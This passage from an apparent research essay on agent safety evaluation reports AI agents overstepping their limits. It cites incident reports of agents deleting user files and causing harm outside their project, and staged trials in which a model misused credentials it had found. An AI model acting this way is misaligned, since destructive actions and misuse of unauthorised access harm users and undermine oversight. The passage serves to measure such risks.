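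The best reply to the objection is that serious harm also occurs when nobody has staged it, as both the TRAVERSE runs and reports from users show. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 207 reports of incidents and security exploits in which agents put files at risk. Agents had deleted data in 39% of them, and 42% involved harm outside the project the agent was working on. In the reports that indicated whether the user had noticed, 83% of users noticed immediately, 10% later, and 8% remained unaware.

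Those reports can't provide a rate either, because nobody files one when an agent does its job properly, and users are unlikely to report damage they never notice. Researchers can use deployment logs to measure how often agents enter dangerous situations, and staged tests to measure what agents do there. The two results can differ widely. In the trials with hidden credentials, for example, misuse occurred in 0.6% of all trials but in 29% of those where Qwen3.5-9B had seen the credentials. Even a very low overall rate can matter when the damage is permanent, since a rate of 0.01% amounts to 100 cases in every million completions.
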